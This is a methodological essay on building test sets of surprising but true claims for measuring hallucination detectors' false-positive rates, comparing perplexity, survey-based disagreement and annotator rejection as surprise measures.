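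They then checked the scores against human judgement using two sets of papers. The first set was 33 papers from three end-of-year lists for 2024: *Nature*'s ten people who shaped science, *Physics World*'s top ten breakthroughs and *Chemical & Engineering News*' fascinating findings. For the second, they asked 11 scientists from different fields to name papers they considered surprising or unsurprising, which produced 33 surprising and 20 unsurprising papers. The table gives average perplexities for the models with the largest and smallest gaps between the scientists' surprising and unsurprising papers.

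| Papers | OLMo-1B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All natural and social science papers | 13.6 | 9.2 |
| On a breakthrough list | 18.7 | 11.8 |
| Named as surprising | 21.8 | 13.2 |
| Named as unsurprising | 13.1 | 9.6 |

The gap between the scientists' surprising and unsurprising papers was 0.92 to 1.31 standard deviations, depending on the model. If perplexities followed a bell curve, a random surprising paper would have a higher perplexity than a random unsurprising one about 74% to 82% of the time. For breakthrough papers against all papers, the gap was 0.44 to 0.68 standard deviations, or about 62% to 68% by the same calculation. Perplexity does track surprise, but too weakly to classify individual papers reliably. The scientists also chose their own examples, and people asked for surprising papers probably think of extreme ones.

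Reviewers' behaviour shows the same pattern, but the effects are much smaller. In a set of 8,005 conference papers, reviewers used words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" more often when a paper had high perplexity. Their stated confidence hardly changed with perplexity, with correlations ranging from −0.002 to −0.05.

To check that perplexity reflects meaning and not phrasing, Zhang and Evans replaced between one and ten words in each of 1,000 abstracts with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. The average change in perplexity levelled off at less than half a standard deviation, and they conclude that the measure is stable. But rewording can still shift one abstract's perplexity by about as much as the gap between breakthrough papers and the rest (0.45 standard deviations on Llama-3-8B), even if the effect averages out over a large group. Wording may matter more for a single claim, because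 ten words are a small part of an abstract, while a claim may have only three or four words that carry its meaning.

The study's main limitation for testing detectors is that it scores whole abstracts rather than single claims. An abstract describes a background, a method and usually several findings, and its perplexity averages over all of them. In one example, Llama-3-8B gave the first token of the technical phrase "distortions-sensitive" a probability of about two in a million, or 19 bits of surprisal. The phrase describes a method of analysis, so the high surprisal may reflect an unusual compound more than an unexpected result. Zhang and Evans traced perplexity word by word through eight abstracts, and the peaks fell in the methods in five and in the findings in three. No study of this size has tested surprisal on single, verified claims.

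Retracted papers also had high perplexity, with 354 of them averaging 12.0 on Llama-3-8B. That was slightly above the average for the breakthrough papers, but the breakthroughs averaged higher on the other three models with comparable figures. Journals retract papers for many reasons besides false findings, so this is not a direct comparison of true and false findings. Still, a detector that flagged abstracts for high perplexity would flag many of the breakthroughs as well as many of the retracted papers.

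### When the detector reads the same probabilities

Surprisal is a especially problematic surprise score because token-probability detectors already use it as evidence of falsehood. *CHORD* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations across models, includes a standard detector based on the perplexity a model assigns to its own answer. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) tests a similar detector and another that converts the perplexities of several possible answers into a measure of uncertainty.

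Suppose a tester defines the surprising stratum as the tenth of true claims with the highest perplexity, and a detector that uses the same perplexities flags that same tenth. The detector's false-positive rate will be 100% in the surprising stratum and 0% elsewhere. This result follows from the definitions, so it gives no information about whether the detector flags true claims that people find surprising. Defining the strata this way also makes comparisons unfair, because a detector that looks claims up in documents will seem much less biased than the one whose scores define the strata.

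Defining the strata with a different model helps only if the two models rank claims differently, and models rank abstracts in nearly the same order. Zhang and Evans found rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 between the four models they compared on journal papers. Michaelov and colleagues trained models with three architectures on the same text, and the probabilities those models gave to words correlated at 0.93 or more after the first 80 steps of training.

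Using a second model to define the strata removes little of the circularity if its scores have a rank correlation of 0.93 with the detector's. In the same example, if both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the detector will flag about 75% of the surprising stratum and 3% of the other truths. With a correlation of 0.5, it would flag about a third of the surprising stratum and 7% of the other truths. It would flag 10% of each only if the two sets of scores were unrelated.

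Models also tend to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three commercial models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. Both papers measured answers rather than token probabilities, but their results suggest that a claim that is improbable under one model will often be improbable under another.

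*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It used one model's perplexity to check another model's answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, this reached an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own uncertainty. So the second model's probabilities must contain information that the first model's do not. Models may well differ more on short answers, where specific knowledge matters, than on abstracts, where vocabulary and style account for much of the score. But when Llama-3-8B answered trivia questions with a supporting text, its own perplexity did better than Qwen2.5-7B's, with an AUROC of 0.89 compared with 0.77.

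Gorbett and Jana's method is itself a hallucination detector that flags whatever a second model finds improbable. *Ask a Local* (2025) compares a statement's perplexity under several models, some of them specialised in the relevant language or subject. Choosing a scoring model that the detector does not use is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The tester should also report the rank correlation between the surprise score and the detector's score on the true claims in the test set. If the correlation is high, the strata need to be based on people's judgements of surprise instead. Surprisal is safer for testing detectors that do not read token probabilities, such as external checkers, although an activation classifier may still learn to track likelihood indirectly.

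## Measuring how many people believe the opposite

Popular disagreement is the share of a population that believes the opposite of a true claim. A survey can measure it without a language model and without asking anyone how surprised they are. If 60% of a country's adults think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, then the true claim that Philadelphia is not the capital (Harrisburg is) has a popular disagreement of 60% in that country. The score doesn't reflect how firmly people hold the belief, which individual surprise ratings partly capture.

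### People who don't know

"Don't know" answers greatly affect the score. The table shows two true claims with invented survey results. The last two columns show what would happen if the survey had no "don't know" option and unsure people's guesses were split evenly between two answers.

| Claim | Believe the opposite | Unsure | Believe the claim | Opposite, if forced to choose | Claim, if forced to choose |
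|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 25% | 15% | 72.5% | 27.5% |
| B | 15% | 70% | 15% | 50% | 50% |

Only 15% of people get each claim right, so a tester who counted everyone else as disagreeing would give both a score of 85%. Popular disagreement is 60% for claim A, which contradicts what most people believe, but only 15% for claim B, which is obscure in that most people have no belief about it.

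Forcing people to choose hides this. Half the population then appears to believe the opposite of claim B, just as it would if firm believers were evenly split. Guessing doesn't change the wrong answer's lead over the right one (45 points for A, zero for B), but the share of people who believe the opposite can no longer be determined from the answers.

The best-known surveys of public misconceptions require people to choose one of the listed answers. Gapminder, a Swedish foundation, surveys what people know about global trends. Gapminder (2017) reports a study that asked people in 14 rich countries 12 factual questions, each with three possible answers. Ipsos' *Mind the Gap* (2017) breaks down the results by question for 12 of those countries, based on 10,024 adults. One question asked how the share of the world's people living in extreme poverty had changed over the previous 20 years. The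 correct answer, "almost halved", was chosen by 7%, while 61% chose "almost doubled" and 32% chose "remained more or less the same".

Blind guessing cannot explain these figures. If guessers chose evenly among the three answers, at most 7% of people guessed "almost halved", so at most 7% guessed each of the other two. At least 54% therefore chose "almost doubled" for some other reason. People also did worse overall than guessing would predict. They averaged 2.2 correct answers out of 12, compared with 4 for guessing, and 15% got every question wrong, compared with 0.8% of guessers.

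Gapminder concludes that people hold false beliefs rather than merely lacking true ones. That is probably right for most of the questions, but some of the 54% may have had only a faint hunch and would have chosen "don't know" if they could. The survey did offer that option on one opinion question, whether the world is getting better or worse. Across all 12 countries, 5% of people chose it, but in Japan 15% did, so adding the option could change some countries' scores more than others'.

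### Which people, where and when

When a question has several wrong answers, researchers must decide which of them count as the opposite. For the poverty question, popular disagreement is 61% if only "almost doubled" counts, and 93% if "remained more or less the same" counts too. The choice also affects comparisons between countries. Popular disagreement is 40% in Japan and 81% in Hungary if only "almost doubled" counts, but 90% and 98% if both answers count, because half of the Japanese respondents said the proportion had stayed the same.

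Some differences between countries remain large however the tester counts. When asked how many children the United Nations expected there to be in 2100, 45% of South Koreans but only 8% of people in Great Britain correctly said 2 billion, the same number as in 2017. This true claim therefore has a popular disagreement of 55% in South Korea and 92% in Great Britain. A tester who groups claims by surprise could put it in the middle stratum for South Korean readers and the top one for British readers.

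The population also has to match the detector's readers in other ways, such as age and education. Ipsos surveyed nobody over 64 and used online panels weighted to resemble each country's population. In a survey of 1,012 people in the United Kingdom, Gapminder reported separate results for the 373 with a university degree. Those results would suit a test of a detector meant for graduates.

Dates matter because both beliefs and facts change. The poverty question was about "the last 20 years", so the same words now make a different claim, and the 2017 shares do not apply to it. Another question was about how many girls finish primary school in low-income countries. Gapminder's *Fact Question 1* bases the correct answer of 60% on a World Bank figure of 63.2% for 2015. Gapminder deliberately left "low-income countries" undefined to see how people interpret the term, so someone with a different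 group of countries in mind may give a wrong answer without disbelieving the claim that the detector will be given.

Newer surveys exist, though none is very recent. Gapminder's *Global Misconception Study 2019* surveyed 15,500 people in 31 countries, using 18 questions. The latest dated survey listed in Gapminder's *Misconception Studies* was about refugees and covered seven countries in June 2023.

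Gapminder also selected which questions to report. The 2017 study had a thirteenth question, about whether climate experts expect the world to get warmer, but Gapminder left it out of the results because 87% of people got it right. The omission doesn't distort the scores for the other 12, but it leaves too few truths that most people accept. Testers should put questions like this one back because they need such truths for comparison.

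### What people think others believe

A survey can also ask people what they think other people believe. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts, of the University of Pennsylvania, did this to find out how common "common sense" is, in a study described in CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*. According to *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025), the study had 2,046 participants, who each saw 50 statements chosen at random from 4,407. For each statement, they said whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would.

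Of 22 people who saw the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 agreed and 21 thought most others would. The statement's consensus is 73%, on a scale where an even split is 0% and unanimity is 100%. Its awareness, the share of people who correctly predicted the majority's view, is 95%. The study takes the geometric mean of the two as the statement's "commonsensicality", which is 83%.

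This score can't measure popular disagreement, because a statement that nearly everyone rejects can score as high as one that nearly everyone accepts. A tester would have to use the raw shares, and only for some of the statements, because raters classed 2,805 of them as opinions and nobody has established which of the other 1,602 are true. The people judging the statements had no "don't know" option. About 23 people judged each statement, so a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, compared with 3 points for a country with 1,000 respondents in the Ipsos survey.

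The second question is more informative if people predict a percentage. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use such predictions to find correct answers that most people reject. Their method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. It works as follows for the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania:

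1. Suppose 60% of people would say "yes" in the real world, where it is not the capital, and 90% would say "yes" in a world where it was.
2. People know roughly how others would vote in each case but are not sure which world they live in, so on average they predict a "yes" vote somewhere between 60% and 90%.
3. The actual "yes" vote is 60%, which is below the prediction.
4. "No" is therefore more popular than predicted, and the method selects it even though it lost the vote.

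The real answers followed this pattern. People who said "yes" expected nearly everyone to agree, while people who said "no" expected to be in the minority, as people who know a surprising truth often do.

The predictions also help a tester distinguish between claims that the same share of people reject. Suppose 60% of people reject each of two true claims, but they expect 60% of others to reject the first and 90% to reject the second. The first is a known controversy, while people wrongly think that almost everyone rejects the second. A reader would probably be more surprised to learn that the second is true, although nobody seems to have tested this. The predictions can also help a tester search a long list for truths that most people reject, because a claim with more support than people expected is a good candidate for checking.

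The method's answers still need checking. Over 490 questions, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote. It made 48% fewer on the state capitals, but only 14% fewer on 80 general-knowledge questions, which are closer to the claims a detector evaluates. For most of those 80, people predicted a nearly even split, which gave the method little information to use. Prelec and colleagues also point out that the method can do no better than the evidence its respondents have. If hardly anyone knows a fact, there is no informed minority to find.

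Their study of art prices shows why a majority tends to reject unlikely truths. Art professionals sorted 90 works into price bands. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of choosing the right band, but a majority of the panel put such a work above $30,000 only 10% of the time. Each person reasonably assumed that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that assumption once per person.

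Whiting and Watts's data do not allow this comparison, because their participants predicted only whether most people would agree with a statement. Everyone who saw "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic" thought most others would agree with it, and 89% agreed. The prediction was correct, so these figures don't show that the statement was less popular than expected.

### Asking a model what people believe

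If language models could predict these shares, a tester would not need a survey. Nguyen and colleagues put both of Whiting and Watts's questions to 35 models and treated each model's probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would answer "yes". They calculated each statement's commonsensicality in that population and compared it with the human score. The best model's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.43. Scores from two random halves of the human participants correlated at 0.60, but the full human scores are more reliable than that figure suggests, because each half had only about 11 people per statement. Newer models were not always better. The correlation was 0.33 for GPT-3.5 and 0.13 for GPT-4o. All 35 models combined explained 36% of the variation in the human scores.

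Many of the models gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, as if the imaginary population were nearly unanimous. They also gave the same answer to both questions about 90% of the time. This is a particular problem for surprising truths, because a well-informed model should agree with the claim but predict that most people would not. But the statements include many opinions and proverbs, and most of the models are several generations old, so current models may do better on plain facts. Until someone shows that they do, a model's guess about public belief is a poor substitute for a survey.

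Gapminder has tested whether chatbots share the public's misconceptions. *Artificial Worldview Benchmark Methodology*, by Zheng, Wollsén and Rosling, describes 365 fact questions, each asked in 108 wordings. Wording could change the answer. For example, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro said North America generates "around 42%" of the world's waste when the text was for a museum poster, but "around 14%", the correct figure, when it was asked to explain its reasoning. Questions like these can supply true claims for testing a detector, but a chatbot's accuracy on them doesn't measure how many people would disagree with each claim.

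### TruthfulQA as a substitute

Researchers who want truths that contradict popular belief usually turn to a ready-made benchmark. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies, to test whether models repeat human falsehoods. One asks whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack. Each question comes with true and false reference answers, and the questions fall into two groups:

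- For 437 "filtered" questions, they wrote questions that they thought some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly.
- They then wrote 380 "unfiltered" questions, using what they had learned about the model's weaknesses but without testing them on it.

TruthfulQA's authors judged, without a survey, that "some people" would answer its questions falsely. A misconception held by 5% of adults qualifies, as does one held by 80%. One question asks for a reasonable defence against someone suspected of being a vampire, and another asks who really caused the attacks of 11 September 2001. The true answers to both would surprise few people, so a tester who treats all 817 questions as counterintuitive will include some ordinary truths in the surprising stratum.

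The benchmark's "human performance" of 94% does not measure popular belief either. It comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each. A second person compared true and false reference answers for 100 questions and disagreed with the authors on 7%. Both exercises test whether the reference answers are right.

Filtering out the questions a model answers correctly raises that model's error rate. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 draft questions correctly every time and gets the other 400 wrong 70% of the time. Its error rate is 28% on the whole draft but 70% on the 400 questions that remain after filtering. This makes comparisons unfair to the model used for filtering. Other models will also do worse on the filtered questions to the extent that they share its mistakes.

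The filter can also affect a detector's false-positive rate. It removes questions that GPT-3 readily answers truthfully, which leaves truths to which GPT-3 tends to assign lower probabilities. A detector that uses GPT-3's token probabilities would probably flag more of these truths, partly because of the filter. This is a milder form of the circularity that arises when a tester defines surprise by the detector's own probabilities.

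Exposure in training data has the opposite effect. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) say in *HalluLens* that TruthfulQA is now saturated because its questions are in training data. A model that has learned the reference answers makes fewer errors on those questions. It also gives the true answers a higher probability, so a token-probability detector will flag fewer of them, as it would with any often-repeated counterintuitive fact. The effects of filtering and exposure won't necessarily cancel out, because their sizes depend on the model.

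Some reference answers are also out of date or were doubtful to begin with. One answer labelled true says recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country. Thailand decriminalised the drug after the benchmark came out and later reversed course. In between, a detector would have been right to flag the answer, but the benchmark would have counted this as a false positive. Bang and colleagues also examined the multiple-choice version, which takes the option with the highest total log-probability as the model's answer. When they let a Llama 3.1 model answer in full, they found more than 200 responses marked wrong, about a quarter of the test, that could have been factually correct.

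A tester could get the missing popular-disagreement scores by asking a survey panel to judge the true reference answers, with a "don't know" option. If each person judged 50 answers, as in Whiting and Watts's study, and 100 people judged each answer, testing one answer to each of the 817 questions would take about 1,600 people. The margin of error for the share who disagree with each answer would be up to 10 percentage points. But a survey would not undo the exposure, so for testing detectors on current models, the money would be better spent on newly written claims.

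## Counting how often annotators reject a true claim

If twenty annotators judge a verified true claim and seven label it false, the claim's annotator rejection rate is 35%. This rate is easy to compute from a fact-checking dataset that includes every annotator's vote, but it can't be computed from the final labels alone.

### From memory or with sources

Annotators who judge from memory report what they believe, so their rejection rate is much like popular disagreement, but it comes from a panel of annotators rather than a sample of the population.

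When annotators may look things up, a rejection can also come from a hurried search, an outdated source or a rule that counts missing evidence as falsehood. Judging from memory and judging after a search can therefore rank claims in opposite orders. Most people might reject the claim about Venus's slow rotation from memory, but few would after one search. A dull fact that appears only in a town's archive might get few rejections from memory and many from annotators who searched and found nothing.

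The rejection rate depends heavily on how a study counts claims with missing evidence. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two of the authors labelled 300 claims against retrieved evidence, and the paper counts "cannot tell from evidence" as unsupported in its agreement figures. A rejection rate calculated that way would mix claims that the evidence contradicts with claims that it doesn't cover.

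*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* shows that the effect can be large when the annotator is a language model. A human annotator had judged 147 of Mistral-7B's 300 answers correct. GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of those 147 when the prompt asked whether the reference answer supported them, and 40 when the prompt asked for contradictions and false details. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 28 with the first prompt and 24 with the second, so models also differ in how they respond to the same prompt.

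The automated checker SAFE shows how search can affect rejection rates. It splits an answer into single facts, searches Google for each and decides from the snippets whether the fact has support. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) ran SAFE on sentences from long AI-written research reports. It accepted 40.6% of the sentences that the benchmark counts as supported and rejected about 59%. Huang and colleagues observe that checkers of this kind often default to "unsupported" when the search fails. Their scoring was also strict, since one unsupported fact was enough to reject a whole sentence. If a human panel stopped after the same searches, its rejection rate would mostly reflect how hard the evidence was to find.

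People respond to how hard a claim is to check. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) studied Community Notes, the programme in which X users attach corrections to posts. Among implausible false claims, 9.4% of those that were easy to check received a note, compared with 5.9% of those that were hard to check. The study doesn't measure how often people reject true claims, but it gives testers reason to record how long annotators searched and what they found.

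### Why the truth label has to come from elsewhere

If a dataset labels claims by its annotators' majority vote, a true claim that most annotators reject is labelled false. No claim labelled true can then have a rejection rate above 50%, so the score would be missing for the most surprising truths.

Hiring more annotators makes a majority vote more likely to reject a true claim that most annotators would reject. If each annotator independently has a 70% chance of rejecting the claim, the majority of a three-person panel will reject it 78% of the time, and the majority of a five-person panel 84% of the time. Larger panels average out individual mistakes, but they don't correct a false belief that most of the panel shares.

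Stricter voting rules also mislabel more true claims. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) tried a rule that labeled a statement inconsistent with its source text if even one annotator objected. With three annotators, such a rule would mislabel a true claim about 49% of the time even if only one person in five rejects it.

Using experts as annotators instead does not guarantee accurate labels. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students in fields such as control theory and public health to judge claims from reports in their own specialisms, and hid 143 claims with known answers among them. The students judged 87 of these correctly, or 60.8%. We can learn little from this about how often experts reject true claims, because only 23 of the hidden claims were true. The other 120 contained planted errors, so at least 33 of the students' 56 mistakes were missed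 errors.

Huang and colleagues' method of choosing true claims is more useful to a tester. They picked narrow claims with an explicit citation, had a model check that the cited source supported each one, and then checked again by hand. When the students later saw how the hidden claims had been made, they agreed with 99.3% of the answers. A tester can verify surprising truths in the same way before any annotator votes on them. The verification should not rely on the detector under test, because the detector would then help set the labels used to score it.

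### How rejected truths distort the false-positive rate

In an invented example, a detector flags 40 of 100 surprising true claims, so its false-positive rate is 40%. The tester doesn't know the claims are true and relies on annotators, who wrongly label 30 of them false, including 25 that the detector flagged.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators label true | 15 | 55 | 70 |
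| Annotators label false | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| All (every claim is true) | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The tester counts 15 flags among 70 true claims and reports a false-positive rate of 21%, about half the real rate. If the detector flags 3% of ordinary true claims and annotators label the ordinary claims correctly, the false-positive rates for surprising and ordinary true claims will appear to differ by 18 percentage points, when the real difference is 37.

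The tester also counts the 25 false alarms missing from the false-positive rate as correct detections, which distorts recall. Suppose the test set includes 100 surprising falsehoods, all correctly labelled, and the detector flags 60. Its recall is 60%, but the tester will count 85 detections among 130 supposed falsehoods and report about 65%.

The size of the distortion depends on how far the annotators and the detector make the same mistakes:

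measured rate = true rate × (share of flagged truths labelled true) / (share of all truths labelled true)

Here that is 40% × 37.5% / 70%, or 21%. If the annotators had rejected 30 truths independently of what makes the detector flag a claim, about 12 of the 30 would have been flagged, and the measured rate would still have been 40% (28 out of 70). If all 30 had been unflagged, the measured rate would have been 57%. So annotator error can bias the rate in either direction. For surprising truths, downward bias is more likely, because a detector and an annotator that both treat "unlikely" as "false" will tend to reject the same claims.

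### Dropping claims without consensus

Many dataset builders try to clean their labels by discarding items on which annotators disagree. This usually makes the remaining labels more accurate, but it can make the measured false-positive rate less accurate.

Suppose three annotators judged each of the 100 truths above, and the table shows their majority votes. All three called 50 of the claims true, and the detector flagged 5 of those. All three called 10 false, and the detector flagged 8 of those. They split on the other 40, and the detector flagged 27 of those. A tester who keeps only the unanimous claims has 60 left. Just 10 of these have the wrong label (17%, down from 30%), but the measured false-positive rate is now 5 out of 50, or 10%. Correcting the 10 wrong labels would raise the rate to only 13 out of 60, or 22%, because the discarded claims included 27 of the 40 false alarms.

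Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025), in *MUCH*, filtered a real benchmark in this way. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each labelled 34,145 claims in 6,448 short answers, using excerpts from a Wikipedia page for each question. The benchmark keeps only the answers in which the two models agreed on every claim, which leaves 20,751 claims, or 61%. The kappa for agreement between two human annotators was 0.80 on a sample taken before the filtering and 0.92 on one taken after.

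Dentan and colleagues conclude that the filter removed ambiguous material, and much of it probably was ambiguous. But they report that annotators sometimes had to look beyond the linked page, typically when a model had given an "unexpected yet potentially factual answer". Annotators are likely to disagree about such answers, so the filter may well have removed some surprising true claims, though nobody has counted them. The best detector in their tests caught 48% of false claims at a false-positive rate of 10%, but that rate applies only to answers that the two labelling models agreed on.

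*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) uses a more lopsided filter. GPT-5-mini labels answers for training detectors, and a second check covers only the answers that the first one called hallucinated. Answers that the second check finds factual are discarded instead of being relabelled as true. The data therefore loses true answers that looked false at first but keeps false answers that looked true. On 1,853 TruthfulQA answers with human labels, GPT-5-mini rejected 8.5% of the correct answers and accepted 0.5% of the incorrect ones.

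### What audits of labels have found

Nahum and colleagues checked samples from four datasets that label whether a statement is consistent with an accompanying text, and found that between 6.2% and 21.2% of the labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. They had several language models relabel 160 items from each dataset. Two of the researchers then re-examined every item on which the models disagreed with the original label, without seeing either verdict. One wrong label marked the statement "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with a text that described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016.

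Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, also checked the labels of 1,749 statements from 14 fact-verification benchmarks. Models flagged 344 statements as suspicious, and the researchers inspected these by hand. Of the 344, 117 had the wrong label (6.7% of the whole set), 159 were ambiguous, and the models were wrong about the other 68. The counts of supported and unsupported statements before and after the corrections imply that more than half of the 117 wrong labels marked a supported statement as unsupported.

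MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth among nine checkers after Seo and colleagues corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous items. It had scored highest on the ambiguous items, so removing them probably contributed to the fall. The labels in both audits record whether a given text supports a claim, not whether the claim is true.

Huang and colleagues also compared their own automated checker with the labels in three older datasets and re-examined the disagreements:

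- On ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, the checker disagreed with 90 of 200 labels. Experts who saw neither verdict re-annotated 30 of the disputed claims and sided with the checker on 28.
- On Factcheck-Bench, it disagreed with 36 of 200 labels, and the authors judged that 32 of those disagreements probably came from the annotation.
- On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, it disagreed with 29 of 188. In 12 cases the abstract supplied as evidence did not justify the label. Experts could settle only 10 of the other 17, and they favoured the checker in 4.

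Their examples include errors in both directions. Factcheck-Bench labels as false the claim that computing with an abacus doesn't need large amounts of energy, while ExpertQA labels as correct a faulty definition of an in-memory database.

Reference answers written by experts can be worse. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an audit of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of specialist knowledge. The grading rejected a model's answers to 98 of these questions, and the audit traced 86 of the rejections to errors in the benchmark, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. It also found errors in 30 of 50 questions from a benchmark on condensed matter theory. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the exam, cites a July 2025 analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse, which estimated that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers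 are likely wrong. A test that treated these answers as correct would count many true statements as hallucinations.

Most of these audits rechecked only the items on which a model disagreed with the label. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark of questions about long documents, acknowledges that selecting items this way leaves the overall error rate unmeasured. This is a serious limitation for surprising truths, because if the annotators and the auditing model share a misconception, they will agree on the wrong label and nobody will recheck the claim. A tester should therefore also check a random sample of the agreed labels against primary sources.

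### Do annotators reject surprising truths more often?

The audits classify errors by dataset or cause rather than by a surprise score, so they don't directly show how surprise affects the error rate. Some of the errors clearly have nothing to do with surprise. Few people would be surprised that an abacus uses little energy, and the correct TruthfulQA answers that GPT-5-mini rejected were typically hedged or incomplete.

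The closest evidence comes from crowd workers who judged statements about COVID-19. In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?*, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2021) used 60 statements, ten from each of the six truth ratings of the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Workers had to give a web address as their source and a written explanation of their verdict. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) uses these explanations to show that workers rated 13 statements as more true or more false than they were, often because they went by how plausible the statements sounded. In most of these cases, they had found a fact-checking page with the correct verdict and then moved their answer towards their own opinion. Among the true statements they questioned was the claim that nobody had suggested cancelling Mardi Gras.

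So annotators with access to sources may still let their expectations influence their judgments. But this evidence comes from written explanations for a small set of political and medical statements, including false ones that workers treated too leniently. It does not measure how much the chance of rejecting a claim rises with how surprising the claim is.

Chatbot users in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* who relied on intuition or common sense describe the same habit. There were only about six of them, though, and the survey did not check whether the answers they dismissed were true.

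A fairly simple direct test would have a panel of annotators judge claims already verified as true, some surprising and some ordinary, with both kinds equally easy to look up. They would judge each claim first from memory and then with sources. Annotators who still rejected a claim after consulting sources would say whether they had found evidence against it, found nothing, or not believed what they found.

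## Whether the four scores pick out the same claims

A tester can use people's ratings, surprisal, popular disagreement or annotator rejection rates to build a "surprising" stratum, but each score may put different claims in it. A detector could then seem biased against surprising truths under one score but not another. The direct test is to apply two scores to the same claims. AutoDiscovery and BrainBench both come close to this, and their results suggest different answers.

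### AutoDiscovery: a shift in a model's belief

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, describe a system that proposes hypotheses about a dataset, writes and runs code to test them, and searches further in areas where the results changed a language model's beliefs. It measures the change as follows:

1. The system asks the model *n* times whether a hypothesis is true, and the model answers "true" *a* times.
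2. It runs the experiment, shows the model the results and asks *n* more times. This time the model answers "true" *b* times.
3. It converts the counts into two probability distributions for the hypothesis, one before the evidence and one after, and measures the distance between them.

before = Beta(1 + *a*, 1 + *n* − *a*)

after = Beta(1 + *a* + *b*, 1 + (*n* − *a*) + (*n* − *b*))

Bayesian surprise = D_KL(after ‖ before)

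A beta distribution spreads probability over values between 0 and 1, and the average of Beta(*x*, *y*) is *x*/(*x* + *y*). D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The hypothesis counts as surprising only if the average reaches or crosses 0.5. For example, if the model answers "true" 24 times out of 30 before the evidence and 3 times out of 30 after it, the average falls from 25/32 (0.78) to 28/62 (0.45), and the hypothesis counts as surprising.

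The second distribution includes the earlier answers because the model's answers after reading the evidence don't otherwise reflect them. GPT-4o's answers on the hypothesis that health strongly predicts lifespan averaged 0.96. After it read 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its answers averaged 0.51, as if the prior had been neutral. Adding the two sets of counts gives an average of 0.74.

But this makes the firmest beliefs the hardest to overturn. A true hypothesis that the model rejects 30 times out of 30 counts as surprising only if the model accepts it all 30 times after seeing the evidence. With 29 acceptances, the average is 30/62, or 0.48, and the system records no surprise. A February 2026 revision lets researchers give the evidence more weight. It also replaces "true" and "false" with five grades of belief and lets the model decline to comment, which separates ignorance from conflicting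 evidence.

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the system's discoveries also surprise people. They report that three people with master's degrees or doctorates in science or technology judged each of 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets. The hypotheses came from searches guided by four signals. The table gives people's average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What guided the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people |
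|---|---|---|
| Shift in the model's belief | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Asking the model whether a hypothesis is surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| Asking the model whether it is interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| Asking the model whether it is useful | 0.21 | 0.78 or less |

People found the four groups about equally interesting (the exact figure for the last group is 0.73), so a general liking for the first group's hypotheses does not explain the gap in surprise. For the top row, the paper reports that 67% of the system's discoveries surprised people (95% confidence interval 63% to 71%), against 11% when the model was simply asked.

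The comparison has several weaknesses. The figure of 1,620 may be the number of judgements, not hypotheses, since the paper's introduction mentions "500+ hypotheses" and 1,620 is three times 540. The survey questions in the appendix ask whether people believe each hypothesis and whether it is useful or interesting, but not whether it is surprising. If the researchers worked out surprise by comparing those beliefs with the experimental results, people's answers would be advance probabilities and so free of hindsight bias, but the paper gives no rule for this comparison. The overall score of 0.67 is also higher than the scores for people with low, medium and high familiarity with the subject (0.64, 0.66 and 0.62), so it can't be a simple average of the three.

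Even at face value, the 67% measures only how often people shared the model's surprise. The paper reports no matching figure for hypotheses that left the model's belief unchanged, so we can't tell how many surprising ones the system missed. Many of the discoveries are also false hypotheses, since the model's belief moved from "supported" to "unsupported" more often than the other way. To use the discoveries for testing detectors, a tester would have to keep only the hypotheses that the data supported, or negate the failed ones to make true claims. *StatefulDiscovery* (2026), a later paper on the same kind of system, argues that the score measures a change in a model's belief, which need not be a scientific surprise.

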